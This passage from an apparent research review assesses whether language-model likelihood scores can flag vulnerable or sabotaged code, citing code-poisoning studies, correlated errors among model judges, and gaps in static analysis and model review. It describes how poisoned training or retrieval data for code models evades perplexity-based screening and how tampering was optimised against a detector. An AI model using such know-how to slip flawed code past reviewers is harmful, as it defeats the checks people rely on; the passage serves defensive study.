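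This difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models. The table shows the results for three commercial models on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Right | Backwards | Called both vulnerable | Called both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 4% | 53% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 2% | 82% | 5% |

These three did respond to the fixes, but in most pairs they gave both versions the same verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend mainly on the code the two versions share.

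They also asked six open models whether each function was vulnerable and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The models rated the vulnerable version as more likely to be vulnerable than the fixed version in only 45% to 55% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the same models' internal activations ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly, and 78% when the two versions were of similar length. The activations therefore reflect the fix even though the yes-or-no probabilities do not. It is still unknown whether the surprisal of the code itself reflects the fix.

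### Judges with the same habits

The diversity that McDanel assumes is meant to rule out shared hidden vulnerabilities, but judges can also share ordinary bad habits that nobody planted. If each of two judges overlooks a harmful edit with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both overlook it is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p at 0.5, this is 25% for independent errors, 37.5% for a correlation of 0.5, and 50% if the judges always err together.

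The results from Datta and colleagues suggest that models tend to have the same weaknesses. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of secure answers among the five models for each of six types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | 47% | 55% |
| Integer overflow leading to a buffer overflow | 57% | 69% |
| SQL injection | 62% | 74% |
| Unchecked buffer copy | 68% | 76% |
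| Hard-coded passwords and keys | 83% | 93% |
| Code injection | 84% | 98% |

All five models did worst on random numbers, and even the best of them produced secure code only 55% of the time. This is indirect evidence about ρ, because the models may have failed on different requests, and a model that writes a flaw may not assign it low surprisal in another model's code.

Adding judges makes the ranking worse if most of them assign a higher likelihood to the flawed version than to the safe one. Suppose the flawed version's log-likelihood is 0.5 nats higher on average, and this gap varies between judges with a standard deviation of 1 nat. If the gap follows a bell curve, a single judge assigns the flawed version a lower likelihood 31% of the time. The average of five judges does so only 13% of the time, because averaging reduces the variation between judges but leaves the average gap unchanged.

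Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough. The seven models that left out the allocation check came from five developers. Similar training data is a plausible explanation for the shared omission, but Blain and Noiseux did not test it.

Models can also share an origin. The 61 open models that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran themselves came from only 13 base families. Eight were variants modified to reduce their tendency to refuse requests, and seven of these scored within 0.035 of their originals on the right-minus-backwards measure. This is limited evidence of shared errors because more than half of the 61 models had scores indistinguishable from zero, so two unrelated models would often be equally close.

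A user could measure how much the judges' errors overlap. Each prospective judge would score a set of vulnerable functions and their fixes, and the user would count how often two judges rated the same vulnerable version as more likely than its fix. If two judges usually erred on the same pairs, using both would add little over using one, even if different developers had trained them.

### Values that are unpredictable anyway

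Constants, addresses and names are often hard to predict in harmless code, so a harmful value may have no higher perplexity than a harmless one in the same position. Subtracting the model's entropy at that position does not distinguish them, because it lowers both scores by the same amount.

*CIPHER* includes two flaws of this kind, hard-coded keys and fixed initialisation vectors. An initialisation vector is a value that an encryption routine combines with a message, and common methods require a new, random one each time. Storing or reusing such a value is dangerous, but the digits themselves may look like those of any harmless constant.

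The probability ratio can still help when a compromised source model assigns one value a probability close to 1, but the ratio would also be large for a correct address that only the source model has learned.

Some harm depends on facts that are not in the code, such as who controls a web address or whether a key is still secret. It can also depend on the rest of the program. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite Risse and colleagues (2025), who inspected functions by hand and found that many were vulnerable only because of how other code called them. The same function can therefore be safe in one program and dangerous in another, but a score based only on its text is the same in both. A reviewer has to check the calling code and compare addresses and package names with the organisation's approved list.

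### Detection tests on poisoned code

Three poisoning studies tested perplexity against tampering meant to be inconspicuous, but in two of them the researchers attribute perplexity's failure to the length of the surrounding code. Those two studies are therefore mainly evidence of dilution.

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) examined training data that an attacker had altered so that a code-completion model would suggest insecure code to certain users. A clean model with 350 million parameters scored how surprising each sample was. Discarding the most surprising 2% of the data removed at most 3.18% of the poisoned samples, while discarding a random 2% would have removed about 2% of them. To remove 80% of the poisoned samples, a defender had to discard at least 48% of the data. The poisoned samples contained only a few improbable tokens among hundreds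 or thousands.

A more local score did not solve the problem. Rubel and colleagues ranked samples by the largest jump in surprisal from one token to the next, this time under the poisoned model, but a defender still had to discard more than half of the data to remove 80% of the poisoned samples.

Another screen looked for samples that were unusually predictable to the poisoned model. This worked much better at first, and discarding 2% of the data removed about half of the poisoned samples in most tests. But many of those samples were near-copies of one another, and the score had apparently been detecting that repetition. In a test on one type of vulnerability with almost no near-copies, discarding 2% of the data removed only 1% of the poisoned samples, and removing 80% of them meant discarding about 72% of the data.

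The attack in *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) poisons a collection of code that a system searches for examples to give the model, making the model's answers needlessly long. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.41 on one set of tasks and 0.58 on the other, and it misclassified many clean examples. *DRAINCODE* attributes these results to the large blocks of normal code surrounding the inserted text. Such dilution would bring the AUROC close to 0.5 but not below it, so something else may have contributed to the 0.41. CodeBERT, trained for this detection task, reached 0.82 and 0.78.

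Only one of these tests, by Tsai and colleagues, optimised the tampering against a likelihood score. They targeted DePA, their own line-deletion detector, using programs from MBPP. DePA's F1 fell from about 0.28 to 0.19. If recall were perfect, an F1 of 0.19 would mean that only about one in ten flagged samples was poisoned. DePA still located the inserted code with an accuracy of 0.70, down from about 0.94. The two versions of ONION scored 0.10 and 0.05. The optimisation may not have found the insertions hardest to detect, so a more determined attacker might do better.

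All three studies test text or dead code added to other material. None tests a plausible change to a working statement, the kind of sabotage a judge is most likely to score as ordinary. The best evidence that a judge would miss such a change is still indirect and comes from the studies of insecure code that models write without any attacker.

### Likelihood beside other checks

Defenders can reply that many attackers are careless, so a check that needs few resources and catches careless tampering is still useful. The results of CleanGen and of KillBadCode, Sun and colleagues' method, give this some support. An additional check is useful only if it catches what the others miss, and DePA did locate dead code that two standard Python checkers had missed.

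For example, tests, static analysis and review might together catch 70% of tampered programs, while likelihood screening catches 10%. If screening's catches are independent of the other checks, adding it raises the total to 73%. If it catches only conspicuous tampering that reviewers would have noticed, the total stays at 70%, and if it catches only what the other checks miss, the total rises to 80%. For accidental bugs, Ray and colleagues got their best average results by combining surprisal with a static checker's warnings, but this may not hold for sabotage.

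Static analysis also has large gaps. Blain and Noiseux tried six established tools on 90 programs in which Z3 had found a triggering value. The tools flagged only two, both for a different dangerous function in the same code. The comparison favours the researchers' own tool, which had selected the 90 programs. CodeQL, one of the six, also applies a stricter standard, since it generally reports an overflow only when it can trace untrusted input to the calculation. Semgrep, another of the six, flagged none of the poisoned samples in five of seven set-ups tested by Rubel and colleagues. Likelihood screening would probably not catch the unchecked allocation either, because that code is so common.

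Review by a language model catches more, but its accuracy is uncertain. Blain and Noiseux returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them, and the models classified 70 as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. GPT-5.2's results on the paired functions show that this concern is realistic.

Datta and colleagues let models revise their code three times using a static detector's warnings, and the share of secure answers rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. They graded the results with the same detector, so part of the gain may come from code that avoids the patterns it detects without being more secure.

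A team also has to decide whether to skip reviewing programs that rank well. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in the code they read, and the team stops reviewing the better-ranked half of its programs. If flaws are equally common in both halves, reviewers now catch 30% of the total. If 80% of the flaws are in the better-ranked half because they are common coding habits, reviewers catch only 12%. The team avoids this loss if it gives poorly ranked programs extra review and keeps reviewing the rest as before.
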